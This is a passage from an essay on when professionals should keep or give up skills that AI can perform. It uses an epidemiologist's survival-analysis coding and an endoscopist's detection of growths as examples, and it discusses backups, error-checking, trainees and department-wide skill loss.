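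An expert has no teacher to set the default, so she has to set it herself. The epidemiologist could instruct her AI system to ask for her own plan before every analysis she requests. She could cancel the instruction at any time, and in the week before a conference she probably would. She would find it harder to skip an explanation that a colleague expects to hear on Thursday. Exams like greCAPTCHA and the questions that Heidari and Mohseni want reviewers to ask work in the same way, because they let people use AI as they like but give them a reason to understand the result.

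### When to let a skill go

Nobody can keep every skill in practice, and trying to would waste much of what AI offers. Heidari and Mohseni point out that few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers calculate by hand what their statistical software does. They think these losses did little harm because the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, who could still answer questions. But AI can take over a task without anyone having the understanding that used to go with it.

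One condition for giving up a skill is that someone else keeps it and can be reached in time. If the AI is unavailable for a week, an epidemiologist can postpone a survival analysis, ask a colleague or relearn the commands. But an endoscopist whose AI fails during a procedure can't wait, because the patient is already being examined. Until hospitals can guarantee a backup, endoscopists need to be able to find growths without help.

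Giving up a skill is also riskier if people need it to notice mistakes in the work they keep. The epidemiologist can give up writing code for survival analyses fairly safely, as long as she can still tell when a result is implausible and test the code on simulated data with a known answer. She shouldn't give up choosing which variables to adjust for, because a bad choice produces no error message and her simulated data may not reveal it. As AI systems become more reliable, such mistakes will become rarer, and skills worth keeping today may no longer be worth practicing.

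Beginners may need a skill that experts can drop. Someone who has written survival-analysis code for fifteen years knows where it tends to go wrong, and may remember this long after forgetting the commands. A student who never writes any won't have learned this in the first place. A department could therefore let senior staff delegate all their coding to AI while requiring trainees to do some by hand.

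Each of these decisions can be reasonable for one person but harmful if everyone makes it. If all twelve epidemiologists in a department stop writing code for survival analysis because each relies on a colleague who can still do it, soon none of them will be able to. It may be enough for two of them to keep the skill, but the department has to know which two and give them time to practise.
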